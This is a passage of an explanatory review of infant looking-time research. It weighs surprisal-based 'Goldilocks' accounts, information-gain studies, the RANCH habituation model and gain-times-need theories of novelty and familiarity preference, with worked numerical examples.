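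In the same regression, infants were 1.69 times as likely to look away when a sound occurred for the first time in a sequence, over and above the effect of its surprisal. The corresponding factor in the three-box experiment was 1.64, just short of significance. These infants therefore tended to look away when something new appeared mid-sequence, which is hard to reconcile with a general preference for novelty.

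Cubit, Canale and colleagues, in *Visual Attention Preference for Intermediate Predictability in Young Children*, tested 72 children aged 3 to 6 with four windows instead of three boxes. They found a small U-shaped curve with both learners and no sign that it differed with age, attention or processing speed. They checked for this by splitting the children in half and seeing whether the curves' margins of error overlapped, which would miss subtle differences.

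Wu, Blanchard and colleagues (2022), in *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information*, showed three-box sequences to five rhesus monkeys. The monkeys received water every 1.5 seconds wherever they looked, so the reward did not favour any event. They too were most likely to look away at very predictable and very surprising events. This U-shaped pattern remained after the controls only with the learner that ignored the order of events, the reverse of the result for infants and sounds.

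| Study | Participants | Order-blind learner | Transition-based learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 42 infants | U, factor 1.05 | not reported |
| Three boxes | 30 infants | U, factor 1.31 | U, factor 1.43 |
| Sounds | 34 infants | no U after controls | U, factor 1.15 |
| Four windows | 72 children | U, factor 1.06 | U, factor 1.06 |
| Three boxes | 5 macaques | U after controls | no U after controls |

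Wu and colleagues warn against reading the last row as a difference between species. Their monkeys had long experience of tasks in which frequencies mattered more than order, and other studies have shown that macaques can track transitions. The caution is sensible, but it also shows that the method lets a researcher count a study as a success if a U appears with either learner, then explain the other learner's failure afterwards. A stricter test would specify the learner in advance.

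### Do single infants show the curve?

The group average can be U-shaped even if no individual infant's curve is. Suppose half of the infants look away mainly from predictable events and the other half mainly from surprising ones. As events become more surprising, looking away becomes less likely in the first half and more likely in the second. The average of the two curves can then be a U, even though no infant in the sample prefers moderately predictable events.

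In *Rich analysis and rational models*, Piantadosi, Kidd and Aslin tested this possibility with data from 41 infants who had watched the three-box sequences. They gave each infant a separate curve, which could be flat, sloping or U-shaped, and estimated all the curves together. Estimating them together pulls each infant's curve towards the group average, most strongly when that infant has little data. Most of the curves were fairly symmetrical Us. The left side rose more than twice as high as the right in two infants, and the right side rose more than twice as high as the left in none.

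Pulling individual infants' estimates towards an average could in principle make a mixture of opposite slopes look like a set of identical Us. To check, Piantadosi and colleagues simulated 41 infants, half of whom preferred predictable events and half surprising ones. The analysis assigned all but one to the correct group. This was a fairly easy test, though, because the simulated preferences were extreme. On average, one extra bit of surprisal multiplied or divided the chance of looking away by about 400, capped at certainty. Milder opposite preferences would be harder to recover. They also say that the curves for individual infants are not very reliable. Their analysis makes two opposed groups an unlikely explanation of the U, but it doesn't establish what a particular infant prefers.

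The analysis also dropped the assumption that infants remember everything. An event i places back in the sequence counted as only

(i + 1)^−λ

of an event, where λ measures how fast the infant forgets. The best estimates were a λ of about 4 and a prior count α of about 0.1. At those values the most recent event counts as 1/16 of an event and the one before it as 1/81.

After the sequence A A A B, this forgetful learner and the ideal one differ in which next event would be surprising. The forgetful learner retains almost nothing of the three As, so it predicts B as the most likely next event.

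| Next event after A A A B | Ideal learner | Forgetful learner |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 bits | 1.69 bits |
| B | 1.81 bits | 1.23 bits |
| C | 2.81 bits | 1.93 bits |

Forgetting also narrows the range of surprisal. With exactly these values, the surprisal of the next A never falls below about 1.07 bits, even after an endless run of As. The lowest point of the group's curve was near 1 bit, so an infant with this memory could barely reach the left side of the U. The estimates for individual infants allow for better memories. With a λ of 2.5, at the low end of their range, surprisal could fall to about 0.54 bits. Even so, the claim that infants lose interest in the very predictable depends on how well they remember what they have just seen, which the experiment did not measure separately.

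### How much depends on the range

*The Goldilocks Effect* uses its curve to explain both novelty and familiarity preferences. When two events both lie to the left of the lowest point, the more surprising one should hold attention better, and when both lie to the right, the less surprising one should. Suppose the lowest point is at 1.25 bits. After ten As and eight Bs, another A scores 0.93 bits and another B scores 1.22, so infants should stay longer for the rarer B. After A A A B, B scores 1.81 bits and C scores 2.81, so infants should stay longer for B, which they have already seen, than for C, which is new.

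This is more precise than Hunter and Ames's account because the scores are calculated from the sequence, not from the infants' looking. But an experiment has to sample both sides of the curve to detect a preference for the moderately predictable. Researchers who used only predictable sequences would find a novelty preference, and those who used only erratic sequences would find a familiarity preference. The very surprising side is also harder to measure. An event scores 4 bits when the learner gave it a one-in-sixteen chance, so such events are rare if the learner forecasts well. The claim that infants turn away from very surprising events therefore rests on fewer observations than the claim that they keep watching moderately surprising ones.

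A significant squared term doesn't guarantee a U either, because a curve that falls steeply and then levels off can also produce a significant squared term. The 2012 team therefore also fitted a curve that could take any smooth shape, and it rose at both ends. But the margins of error around that curve don't account for differences between infants, so they are probably too narrow.

Another difficulty is that the lowest point moves. It was about 1.25 bits with one box, near 1 bit in the analysis of individual infants and about 2 bits in the raw data for sounds. Some movement is natural, because the number of possible events and the assumed memory both change the scale. But the theory doesn't predict where the lowest point will fall in a new experiment, which partly brings back the problem of Hunter and Ames's unknown threshold. Raz et al. (2025), whose own habituation data show a steady novelty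 preference and no such curve, tried to build a working version of the Goldilocks account to compare with their RANCH model. In the published reviews of *A stimulus-computable rational model of visual habituation in infants and adults*, they explain that they gave up because the account left too much open, including the exact shape of the inverted U.

One remedy would be to fix the curve in one experiment and use it to predict another. Black and Werker (2020), in *Infant looking-time preferences*, planned something close to this with existing data from 120 infants who had listened to an artificial language and then heard its words again in a test. They treated steady attention followed by more frequent looking away as a sign that an infant had learned. They predicted that these infants would find the language's words too predictable and prefer novel items at test, while infants who had learned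 less would prefer the more predictable items. They published these predictions before finishing the analysis and reported no results, so their work doesn't provide evidence for or against the measure. Their definition of learning would also need an independent check, because an infant may start looking away out of tiredness.

### What the infant is after

The U is a correlation between a score and looking, and several mechanisms could produce it. *The Goldilocks Effect* suggests two reasons to turn away from a very surprising event. The event may indicate that the sequence has no pattern worth learning, or it may take too much effort to encode, since surprisal is also the number of bits an ideal learner needs to store what happened. In the auditory paper, Kidd and colleagues consider their results equally compatible with a low-level perceptual filter that discards observations too implausible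 to trust, which would not involve a learning strategy. Infants might also be following learning progress, which is often highest at intermediate surprisal.

None of these studies measured whether the infants learned more from the events they watched, as Cubit and colleagues acknowledge about their own task. Calling the preference a good strategy for learning is therefore an interpretation. Raz et al. add that scores of this kind do not explain why an infant keeps looking at a single picture when it could take the picture in at once.

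An infant's motive would affect how long it watched a box that opens on a toy exactly half the time. Like the object that moved at random, the box stays surprising after there is nothing left to learn, and its surprisal of 1 bit per opening is close to the level infants preferred in the first experiment. An infant who wanted moderate surprisal for its own sake would keep watching, while one who wanted to learn would soon stop. Both would avoid a box that was always full and watch the first few openings of a new one.

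## Finding which quantity drives looking

Surprisal stays at 1 bit every time that half-and-half box opens, so an infant who soon tired of the box would not be responding to surprisal. Researchers have compared surprisal with two alternatives. An infant may respond to the information gain it has just received, treating one useful observation as a sign that more will follow, or to expected information gain, which is how much it can expect to learn by looking again.

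Habituation can't separate the three quantities, because all of them tend to fall as a picture repeats and rise when a new one appears. They diverge when something odd happens late in a sequence that the infant has largely worked out. For example, suppose a shape can appear in any of four places, and the counting learner starts as if it had seen the shape once in each. The shape appears in the top left corner eight times in a row, then appears a ninth time either there or somewhere else.

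| Event, in bits | Surprisal | Information gain received | Expected gain from the next appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First appearance | 2.00 | 0.078 | 0.054 |
| Ninth, in the usual corner | 0.42 | 0.0014 | 0.0092 |
| Ninth, somewhere else | 3.58 | 0.038 | 0.0095 |

An infant who follows surprisal should look longest after the stray ninth appearance. An infant who follows received gain should look longest after the first appearance and second longest after the stray ninth. An infant who follows expected gain should also look longest after the first, but almost equally long after the two ninth appearances, because one stray hardly changes how much is left to learn.

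The middle column compares successive forecasts of where the shape will go, as the infant studies do. If it compared beliefs about the hidden odds instead, received gain would be 0.55 bits for the stray ninth appearance and 0.44 for the first, and it would rank the three events in the same order as surprisal. So a study's finding that infants follow information gain and not surprisal depends partly on how the study defined information gain.

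### Eight-month-olds and the wandering shape

*Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning* (Poli, Serino and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment close to this example. In each trial, a shape appeared in the middle of the screen for a second, vanished, and reappeared in one of the four quarters for a second and a half. Each infant could see 16 sequences of up to 15 trials. Each sequence had a favoured quarter, where the shape reappeared on every trial in four of the sequences, on 80% of trials in six, and on 60% in the other six. A sequence stopped when the infant looked away for more than a second, and the next one began when the infant looked back.

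The 2020 dataset covers 50 infants. For every trial, Poli and colleagues calculated the surprise of the event, the predictability of the sequence so far and the information gain. Information gain predicted looking more strongly than surprise or predictability did. Infants looked longer when the ideal learner learned more from a trial, and tended to look away once it had little left to learn from the trials.

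De Boer and colleagues later repeated the group analysis on a larger sample that included the 2020 infants, so it is not an independent replication. Information gain again predicted longer looking (β = 66.21, p = 0.002), and surprise had no significant effect (β = −17.94, p = 0.37). Unlike in 2020, infants also looked longer when the sequence had been less predictable (β = −57.76, p = 0.004). All three coefficients have standard errors of about 20, which suggests the measures were on a common scale. If so, the effects of information gain and predictability are too similar in size to rank. The result favours information gain over surprise, but doesn't show that it matters more than predictability.

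The predictability effect is also ambiguous. Infants who stayed longer with unpredictable sequences may have expected to learn more from them, or they may simply have liked the variety.

Unlike the studies of moderately predictable events, the experiment checked whether infants had learned. Infants moved their eyes to the shape about 180 milliseconds faster when it appeared in the favoured quarter than when it appeared elsewhere, so they had evidently learned where it usually appeared.

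A different analysis makes the looking-time result less secure. *Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence* combined the 2020 infants with 40 new ones and analyzed 73 of them. Infants were again less likely to look away when information gain was higher, but they also looked at the shape for less time (coefficient −0.57, 94% credible interval −0.99 to −0.20). De Boer and colleagues found the opposite effect on looking time with largely the same infants. The difference may arise because trials had a fixed length and infants took longer to look at the shape on informative trials, which left them less time to keep looking at it. De Boer and colleagues controlled for this delay, whereas the other paper mentions only trial number as a control. Whether an infant looked away is therefore probably a safer measure than how long it looked at the shape.

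The same paper offers some evidence that infants anticipate information. Infants could easily learn the favoured quarter in the first few trials of a sequence, and later trials added little. As infants saw more sequences, the information in late trials had less and less weight in the best-fitting model of their behaviour, while the weight of early trials didn't change. This shift would make sense if infants had learned that late trials offer little information, but not if they responded only to the information they had just gained. Tiredness could also explain it, even though the model included a separate term for declining attention, because every infant saw the sequences in the same order and few reached the later ones.

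### Information gain at 8 months and IQ at 3½ years

Infants differed in how closely their looking followed information gain, and De Boer and colleagues tested whether this difference predicted later intelligence. Of the 90 infants who had done the task, 70 gave usable data, and 60 of those completed an intelligence test at three and a half. For each child, De Boer and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how steeply looking time had risen with information gain at 8 months, controlling for surprise, predictability and trial number. They call this slope the infant's curiosity.

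Infants with higher slopes tended to have higher IQs, but only at the top of the range. A flexible curve relating the two explained 22% of the variance in IQ (p = 0.006) after adjustment for the parents' education. When de Boer and colleagues split the children into thirds by curiosity, the relationship was significant in the top third (20 children) and absent in the other two.

The researchers had preregistered the study, meaning that they had publicly fixed their plan in advance. They then departed from it in three ways:

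- They measured curiosity from looking time, where the plan had specified whether the infant looked away.
- They fitted a flexible curve in place of a straight line.
- They added a rule for removing outliers, which excluded one infant.

They report making these decisions before the analysis, and they disclose that the planned straight-line fit showed no significant relationship (p = 0.27). A more constrained curve did show one, but it explained only 10% of the variance. The first change matters too, because the relationship between looking time and information gain reversed between the two analyses. Because so few children account for the effect, the link to IQ is a promising hypothesis that needs testing in a new sample. The families were also unusually well educated, with at least one caregiver holding a higher-education qualification in 93% of them.

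If the slope measures something stable, it is something other than the speed of habituation. De Boer and colleagues cite 2024 work by Poli, Ghilardi and colleagues, which found that habituation was related to processing speed but not to sensitivity to information gain. *Predictive coding and attention in developmental cognitive neuroscience* describes a study of 8-month-olds in which some infants did not habituate but looked longer at information-rich stimuli and still preferred the new item to the familiar one. A novelty preference can therefore appear without the decline in looking that usually precedes it.

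### How RANCH works

RANCH, short for Rational Action, Noisy Choice for Habituation, explains long looks at a single picture by assuming that perception is noisy. Each moment of looking gives the learner one noisy sample, and combining several gives a clearer impression.

The first version of the model, in *Habituation Reflects Optimal Exploration Over Noisy Perceptual Samples* (Cao, Raz and colleagues, 2023), represented each picture as a hand-written list of six features, each present or absent. The version in *A stimulus-computable rational model of visual habituation in infants and adults* starts from the images themselves and works in four steps.

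1. An image-recognition network called ResNet-50, already trained on a large collection of labelled photographs, turns the picture into a list of numbers. A standard compression method reduces the list to three numbers, which place the picture at a point in a three-dimensional space. Pictures that look alike to the network lie close together.
2. The learner receives a sample of that point, shifted at random by perceptual noise.
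3. The learner uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about a concept, roughly "the kind of thing I am being shown". The concept is a bell-shaped cloud in the space, with an unknown centre and an unknown spread.
4. The learner works out how much the next sample should change those beliefs, and compares that with a fixed amount that it assumes it could learn by looking elsewhere. It then either takes another sample or looks away.

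The last step involves chance. In the 2023 version, the probability of looking away was

p(look away) = EIG(surroundings) / [EIG(next sample) + EIG(surroundings)].

The best-fitting value for the surroundings was 0.01. If the next sample is expected to yield 0.04, the learner has a 20% chance of leaving. The chance rises to 50% when the expected yield is 0.01, and to 80% when it is 0.0025. The newer version compares the exponentials of the two quantities, but in both versions the learner is more likely to leave as the expected yield from the picture falls.

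Repeated exposure makes the learner less uncertain about the concept, so each further sample of the same picture is less useful and the learner habituates. A new picture falls far from the concept's centre, which makes the learner uncertain again about where that centre is and how much the concept varies. Further samples become more useful, and looking recovers.

### The two experiments

The first experiment in the 2025 paper extends the infant study that varied the number of exposures to an animated animal. Raz et al. added 37 to the earlier 66, for a total of 103 infants aged 7 to 10 months. The new group saw the animal 2, 4 or 6 times before the test, which filled in the range from 0 to 9. A matching online experiment recruited 470 adults, who pressed a key whenever they wanted to move on.

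With the new group included, infants still looked less at the familiar animal the more often they had seen it. The analysis also tested for a curved relationship between exposure and looking, which both the Hunter and Ames model and the Goldilocks account would suggest, but found no evidence of one. Adults showed the same steady decline.

*Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* (Šimkovic and Träuble, 2021) provides a partial check from another laboratory. Infants aged 3 to 11 months saw a simple stimulus 1, 3, 5 or 7 times before it changed. Their looking recovered more after 5 and 7 exposures, as RANCH would predict, but the difference was not statistically robust.

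The second experiment held exposure at 8 or 9 repetitions and varied how much the test picture differed from the familiar one. It tested 123 infants, 57 over Zoom and 66 through a website where parents ran the session. A separate group of 35 infants, who had no exposure phase, looked about equally long at all the types of picture, so no type was inherently more attractive. The table gives the infants' extra looking relative to the familiar animal, and ranks the size of the recovery in adults and in RANCH.

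| Test picture | Infants' extra looking | Rank in adults | Rank in RANCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fruit or vegetable | about 40% | 1 | 1 |
| Two of the same animal | about 40% | 4 | 3 |
| A different animal | 21% (not significant) | 2 | 2 |
| The same animal facing the other way | 7% (not significant) | 3 | 4 |

Raz et al. used the parameters that best fitted the first experiment to predict looking times in the second. The predictions explained 66% of the variance for infants and 72% for adults, with typical errors of 1.26 and 0.16 seconds. Before the comparison, the researchers stretched and shifted the model's sample counts to match the observed times, so these percentages measure how well RANCH captures the differences between conditions. They also had to shrink the distances between pictures more than in the first experiment, because the fruit and vegetables lay so far from the animals.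 This made the test slightly less strict than reusing every setting.

To check the quality of their infant data, Raz et al. had preregistered a test of whether looking recovered when infants saw a different animal. The Zoom group passed, looking about 39% longer, but the website group failed, looking 7% longer. Raz et al. kept the website group anyway and reported this as a departure from their preregistration.

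RANCH's predictions were also wrong for the pairs of animals. The model represents a pair as a slightly different-looking picture, while infants apparently noticed the number. *Surprise isn't symmetrical* reanalyses the adult data and finds a related problem. The visual distance between one animal and two is the same in both directions, so a learner guided only by that distance should respond equally to an animal appearing and to one disappearing, but adults looked longer when one appeared. People may well look to gain information, but some of that information seems to be about objects, which the network's three numbers don't represent.

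### Removing parts and swapping quantities

Researchers have tested RANCH mainly by removing or scrambling parts of it and checking how much worse it fits. In *Predicting graded dishabituation in a rational learning model using perceptual stimulus embeddings*, Cao, Raz and colleagues (2024) did this for the adult half of the second experiment. An earlier version of the model, with parameters carried over from another dataset, explained 75% of the variance. This fell to 57% when they shuffled which picture went with which point in the space, to 45% when they removed the perceptual noise, and to 28% when they replaced the learner's choices with random ones. The margin of error for the shuffled version ran from 8% to 89%, so the evidence for noise and learning is stronger than the evidence for that particular map of the pictures. In the 2025 paper, removing noise or learning also made the fit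 much worse, for infants as well as adults.

RANCH can also base the decision to keep looking on received gain or surprisal instead of expected gain. In 2023, Cao and colleagues fitted all three versions to data from 380 adults who had looked through sequences of animated creatures. The correlations with looking time were nearly identical, at 0.92 for expected gain and surprisal and 0.93 for received gain. Expected gain had the largest average error, at 0.19 against 0.13 and 0.12 for the other two. In 2025, however, Raz et al. found that expected and received gain fitted about equally well, and that surprisal fitted worse in both infants and adults.

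Surprisal failed mainly on the familiar pictures, probably because perceptual noise never goes away. However well the learner knows a picture, each blurred sample differs a little from the last and so remains slightly surprising. An agent that followed surprisal would therefore keep looking at a picture it had fully learned, much as it would keep looking at a screen of static.

This makes surprisal the weakest candidate for infants looking at pictures, though we don't know by how much. Raz et al. compared the versions by cross-validation, which fits a model to part of the data and measures its error on the rest. A reviewer for *eLife* objected that, without a formal test, readers couldn't tell whether the difference was meaningful. Raz et al. replied that the errors on unseen data are the appropriate comparison and that significance tests are not usually recommended for this. Cross-validation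 guards against overfitting, but it doesn't by itself show how often a new sample of infants would reverse the ranking.

The experiments could not distinguish received gain from expected gain. When the reviewer asked whether any situation would separate them, Raz et al. left the question to future work. Steady repetition is a poor test because both quantities fall together. A stray event late in a well-learned sequence would be a better test, since it raises received gain about 26-fold in the example above while leaving expected gain almost unchanged. The wandering-shape task contains such events, but de Boer and colleagues didn't include expected gain in their regression.

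Infants may not calculate expected gain, even if their looking resembles it. The calculation is slow. Simulating an experiment with one parameter setting took about 10 hours on a graphics processor. Responding to the gain just received takes far less computation and, in a stable environment, produces nearly the same behaviour. Looking away from each picture at the right moment therefore doesn't show that an infant or a machine predicted what it would learn.

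### The missing U

RANCH's data show neither an early preference for the familiar nor the U-shaped curve of *The Goldilocks Effect*. But in both sets of findings, infants look away once a sequence or picture is so predictable that they have little left to learn from it, as any theory based on information gain would predict.

The results conflict for very surprising events. A new animal after nine identical showings should be highly surprising, yet infants looked longer at it. In the second experiment, infants also didn't turn away, even when a vegetable followed a series of animals. In the three-box sequences, however, infants were more likely to look away when events were very surprising, and a toy's first appearance, if anything, tended to make them look away.

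Information gain does not explain that departure. After the stray ninth appearance in the example, the ideal learner has gained more than it would have from a regular one and expects to gain slightly more from the next, so it has no reason to look away. If infants really do abandon very surprising events, something else is causing it, such as a limit on how much they can encode in two seconds.

A difference between the tasks could account for much of this. A toy in the three-box experiment appeared for a moment and another event soon followed, so an infant who was surprised by it couldn't study it further. Looking away meant leaving the whole sequence of events. In the RANCH experiments, the new animal stayed on the screen, moving, for up to a minute, so the infant could keep studying it. The infants in the three-box experiment also had to learn the odds of various events, while those in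 the RANCH experiments had to learn the appearance of a single kind of object. Raz et al. accept that RANCH covers only visual habituation, and they added the word "visual" to the paper's title.

The wandering-shape task is a stream of events like the three boxes, but it doesn't settle the matter in favour of information gain, because de Boer and colleagues fitted a straight line to surprise. If infants look less at both extremes of surprise, the two ends can cancel and leave a nearly flat line, much like the non-significant one in that study. The Goldilocks analysis tested whether the effect of surprisal is curved but did not compare surprisal with information gain.

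*eLife*'s assessment of the first version of *A stimulus-computable rational model of habituation in infants and adults* called the evidence "solid" but said that tests comparing the model, RANCH, with other accounts were desirable. The revised paper still contains no such test, though its assessment calls the evidence "compelling". The paper explains that other theories aren't specified well enough to predict looking times from images. That is a fair criticism of those theories, but RANCH's success against versions of itself with a part removed shows only that it needs its parts. A different theory with equally good parts might predict the same steady decline in looking.

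Both sides could learn from a three-box sequence in which each toy stayed in view until the infant looked away. If infants lingered over the most surprising toys, the pace of the original task probably produced the right-hand side of the U. If they still looked away early, RANCH would have to include a reason for infants to stop looking at something they could still learn from.

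## When the environment makes the new or the familiar worth attending to

An infant might turn away from a surprising toy because it doesn't expect to see that toy again. Learning about a thing is useful only if the thing comes back, and a toy that has appeared once in twenty events may not come back soon. *A Rational Information Gathering Account of Infant Habituation* (Karni, Mattar and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory of infant looking on this idea and uses it to explain why an infant would ever prefer the familiar, which information gain alone can't explain.

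On average, a learner gains less information from each sample than from the one before, though an unusual sample can leave it less certain than it was. When it estimates a fixed quantity from n noisy samples, its typical error falls in proportion to 1/√n, so the second sample cuts the error by 29% and the eleventh by only 5%. If two pictures are equally complex, an infant can therefore learn more from the one it has never seen than from the one it has partly learned. A learner such as RANCH, which looks only to gain information, should prefer the new picture after any amount of exposure to the other.

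### Gain and need

Karni and colleagues multiply two quantities:

value of looking = gain × need.

Gain is how much the learner expects to learn from its next look. Need is how many times it expects to meet the stimulus again, with encounters further in the future counting for less. The formula comes from Mattar and Daw's work on planning. In their decision problems, learning about a situation improves a person's choice there, and the person benefits each time the situation recurs. Infants in looking experiments earn no rewards, so Karni and colleagues assume that the information itself has value at every later encounter.

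Need rises with experience, because things that have turned up often tend to turn up again. In its simplest form it follows the ideal learner's counting rule, with a prior count of 1 for each stimulus. The full model lets old appearances fade and leaves room for things the infant has never seen:

need(k) ∝ φₖ / (Σφ + α), with φₖ = Σ exp(−λ · time since each appearance of k).

A higher α means new stimuli turn up more often, and a higher λ means past appearances stop counting sooner. To calculate gain, the model represents a stimulus as ten yes-or-no features, each with an unknown probability, and adds up the expected information gain for each. If the learner starts with no idea of the probabilities, the expected gain is about 2.8 bits from its first look and about 2.0 from its second.

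In the simulations, need rises and then levels off while gain falls towards zero. Their product rises and then falls, so the learner prefers the familiar stimulus for a while and then switches to the new one, as Hunter and Ames proposed. Karni and colleagues collected and analysed no data. They support the model by showing that its curves have the same shape as some published ones.

### A simplified example

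A simpler model, for illustration only, shows when a familiarity phase appears. Suppose the learner wants to estimate one number and starts with a variance of 1. Each look shows it the number plus noise of variance s. After n looks the remaining variance is s/(s + n), so one more look reduces it by

gain = s / ((s + n)(s + n + 1)).

Let need be n + 1. The table compares a noisy stimulus (s = 4) with a clear one (s = 1).

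| Past encounters (n) | Need | Gain, noisy | Value, noisy | Value, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.133 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.095 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.071 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.044 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 11 | 12 | 0.017 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 21 | 0.007 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

A new noisy stimulus is always worth 0.20. A familiar one is worth more until the learner's eleventh encounter with it, when the two are equal. After that, the learner prefers the new one. A clear stimulus loses value from the start, so the learner never goes through a familiarity phase with it.

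The first encounter doubles need, so the learner comes to prefer the familiar stimulus only if that encounter cuts gain by less than half. In this example, that requires the noise, s, to be greater than 2. The preference then switches to the new stimulus at n = s² − s − 1, so doubling the noise from 4 to 8 delays the switch from 11 encounters to 55. Noisy or difficult stimuli can therefore produce a familiarity phase that easy ones lack. If past encounters had no effect on need, only gain would vary, and the learner would prefer the new stimulus at every level of noise.

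### Complexity, age and repeated encounters

Karni and colleagues represent complexity by the number of features. In their simulations, a learner takes longer to switch to the new stimulus when there are more features, as Hunter and Ames would expect. This delay arises because Karni and colleagues take the logarithm of gain before multiplying it by need. Without the logarithm, ten times as many features should multiply the value of both stimuli by ten, since gain is a sum over features, and the learner should switch at the same point. They use the logarithm to make the scales of gain and need compatible, and their theory of value gives no other reason for it, so the prediction about complexity is weaker than it looks.

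The effect of age is also hard for the model to explain. Older infants might expect things to recur over longer periods and might sort what they see into finer categories. Both changes would delay the switch, whereas Hunter and Ames proposed that older infants switch sooner. Karni and colleagues suspect that faster learning outweighs both effects. This is plausible, but it is an assumption, and the model would also have fit the opposite result.

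Their most distinctive prediction is that the number of encounters matters separately from total viewing time. Repeated showings give the infant evidence that a picture will come back, which a single long showing does not. If gain depends mainly on total looking time, five two-second showings should favour the familiar picture more than one ten-second showing. Karni and colleagues propose an experiment of this kind that would vary the spacing of encounters while holding total exposure constant.

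They also suggest that this distinction helps explain why familiarity preferences are hard to find. In *ManyBabies 5*, Kosie and colleagues vary the length of one continuous exposure, so a failure to find a familiarity preference there would not count heavily against the need-and-gain model. The infant experiment by Raz and colleagues is stronger evidence against the model, because curtains opened and closed around each three-second showing of the animal. Infants therefore had several distinct encounters with it, but they showed no familiarity preference. Karni and colleagues reply that infants' looking may be too noisy for such experiments to detect or rule out a brief preference.

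The published curves that Karni and colleagues cite in support of their account can be explained in other ways. In the one-box experiment from *The Goldilocks Effect*, infants were more likely to look away at both extremes of predictability. Under Karni and colleagues' account, a toy that appears often has little gain left, and a toy that appears rarely has little need. But a box that is almost always empty is also very predictable, so the infant may look away because the empty openings are dull, not because it has judged the toy too rare to be worth attending to.

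Another of their examples is Roder and colleagues (2000), who showed infants the same picture beside a series of new ones. The infants first preferred the familiar picture, then the new ones. However, the researchers aligned each infant's trials at the point where it began to prefer the new picture consistently, and this method can produce part of this shift. If infants chose at random and "consistently" meant three new pictures in a row, about 64% of their choices before that point would still be of the familiar picture, because the three new choices that define the point are excluded.

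The third example concerns forgetting. In several studies, infants who had habituated to a stimulus preferred a new one immediately afterwards but preferred the old one after long delays of up to three months. *When familiarity not novelty motivates information-seeking behaviour* describes a similar pattern that Richmond and colleagues found in adults looking at faces. The adults preferred new faces after delays of up to two weeks, had no preference after six weeks, and preferred the old faces after a year. Karni and colleagues explain the infant results by supposing that gain recovers as memory fades. This explains a preference for the old picture only if the infant still expects to see it after forgetting much of what it looked like. That may be true after a few weeks, but it seems unlikely after a year without seeing it.

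### When the past predicts the future

Dubey and Griffiths had used a similar product to explain adult curiosity in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity* (2020). They wanted to know why people are sometimes most curious about what they know least and sometimes about what they half know. They imagine an agent that will later meet items it cannot choose, and will earn a reward whenever it responds correctly. If item k has probability pₖ of coming up and the agent has probability cₖ of knowing the response, its knowledge is worth

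V = Σ pₖ · cₖ.

Confidence c grows with the number of exposures h, quickly at first and then more slowly:

c = 1 − exp(−γh),

where γ is how easy the item is to learn. The agent should study whichever item raises V fastest, and Dubey and Griffiths equate curiosity with that rate:

curiosity = γ · p · exp(−γh) = γ · p · (1 − c).

What the agent should be most curious about now depends on how p is related to h. If past exposure doesn't predict what will come up, p is the same for every item, and the agent should be most curious about whatever it knows least. If items come up in proportion to past exposure, curiosity is proportional to γh · exp(−γh). This peaks when h = 1/γ, at a confidence of about 63%. The agent has little curiosity about unfamiliar items because it is unlikely to need them, and little about very familiar ones because it already knows the answers.

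If an item's chance of coming up is strictly proportional to how often the agent has met it, one it has never met has no chance of coming up and so no value. Adding 1 to each count, as in the simplified example above, fixes this. A familiarity phase then appears only if the first exposure teaches less than half of what there is to know about the item.

Dubey and Griffiths give the example of someone who lives in San Francisco and is more curious about the weather there than in Kakamega, a town in Kenya. If the same person is about to move to Kakamega for a job, their curiosity should shift to Kakamega, a place they know nothing about. They know no more about either place than before, but they now expect to need information about Kakamega.

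Their first experiment recruited 303 people online and analysed 253, leaving out those who had revealed either every answer or none. Participants saw 40 trivia questions and rated their confidence and curiosity about each. They then learned how the experimenters would pick ten of the questions for a quiz that paid eight cents per correct answer. For one group, questions they felt confident about were more likely to be picked, while for the other, every question was equally likely. Participants could then reveal any answer, but had to wait ten seconds for it.

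In the first group, the fitted chance of revealing an answer peaked at about 48% confidence, where it was about 14 percentage points higher than at zero confidence. The model predicts a peak at 50% if a question's chance of selection is proportional to confidence, c, because curiosity is then proportional to c(1 − c). In the second group, the chance of revealing an answer fell by about 27 percentage points between zero and full confidence, with no significant curve.

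Individuals varied more than the group averages suggest. In the second group, the steady decline was more common than chance would predict, but so were two of the four possible inverted-U patterns. Before anyone knew about the selection rule, both groups reported the most curiosity at moderate confidence. People may assume by default that they will need what they have encountered before.

The second experiment varied difficulty. The 209 participants played three games in which they had to discover the sequences of arrow keys that unlocked boxes. The sequences were one key long in one game, three in another and six in the third. After a brief trial of each game, participants had 30 guesses to practise as they liked, then a chance to win 25 cents on one game. The table shows how they spent those 30 guesses on average.

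| Condition | Participants | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four trial guesses per game, any game equally likely | 78 | 6.7 | 14.0 | 9.3 |
| Eight trial guesses per game, any game equally likely | 64 | 4.2 | 12.5 | 13.3 |
| Four trial guesses per game, hard game 80% likely | 67 | 4.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

People practised the hard game more when they had already had more experience of all three games, and more still when they knew the hard game would probably come up. Both increases over the first condition were significant. In the extra-experience condition, however, the hard game led the medium one by less than one guess, and the reported test compares all three games together. This result is therefore weak evidence that extra experience made the hard game people's favourite.

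Both experiments show that people study sensibly when paid to prepare for a test. This may or may not extend to curiosity with nothing at stake. Dubey and Griffiths deliberately use "curiosity" to mean information-seeking with any motive. In *Exploratory choice reflects the future value of information*, Rich and Gureckis found a similar sensitivity when people could approach or avoid an uncertain prospect. Participants explored more when they expected to encounter the prospect more times in the future. When they didn't know how many times they would encounter it, they responded to how often it came up relative to others.

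### Predicting a learner's preference

Whether a learner that values useful information prefers the new or the familiar depends on what it expects to meet again and how much it learns from one look. Neither "learners seek novelty" nor "learners prefer what they half know" therefore holds in general. The table assumes that the new and familiar items are equally difficult and equally important, and that the first encounter with an item doubles need where the past predicts the future.

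| What the learner expects | Easy items | Hard or noisy items |
|---|---|---|
| Common things stay common | New throughout | Familiar first, then new |
| The past says nothing about the future | New throughout | New throughout |
| Only familiar things will come back | Familiar, until fully learned | Familiar, until fully learned |

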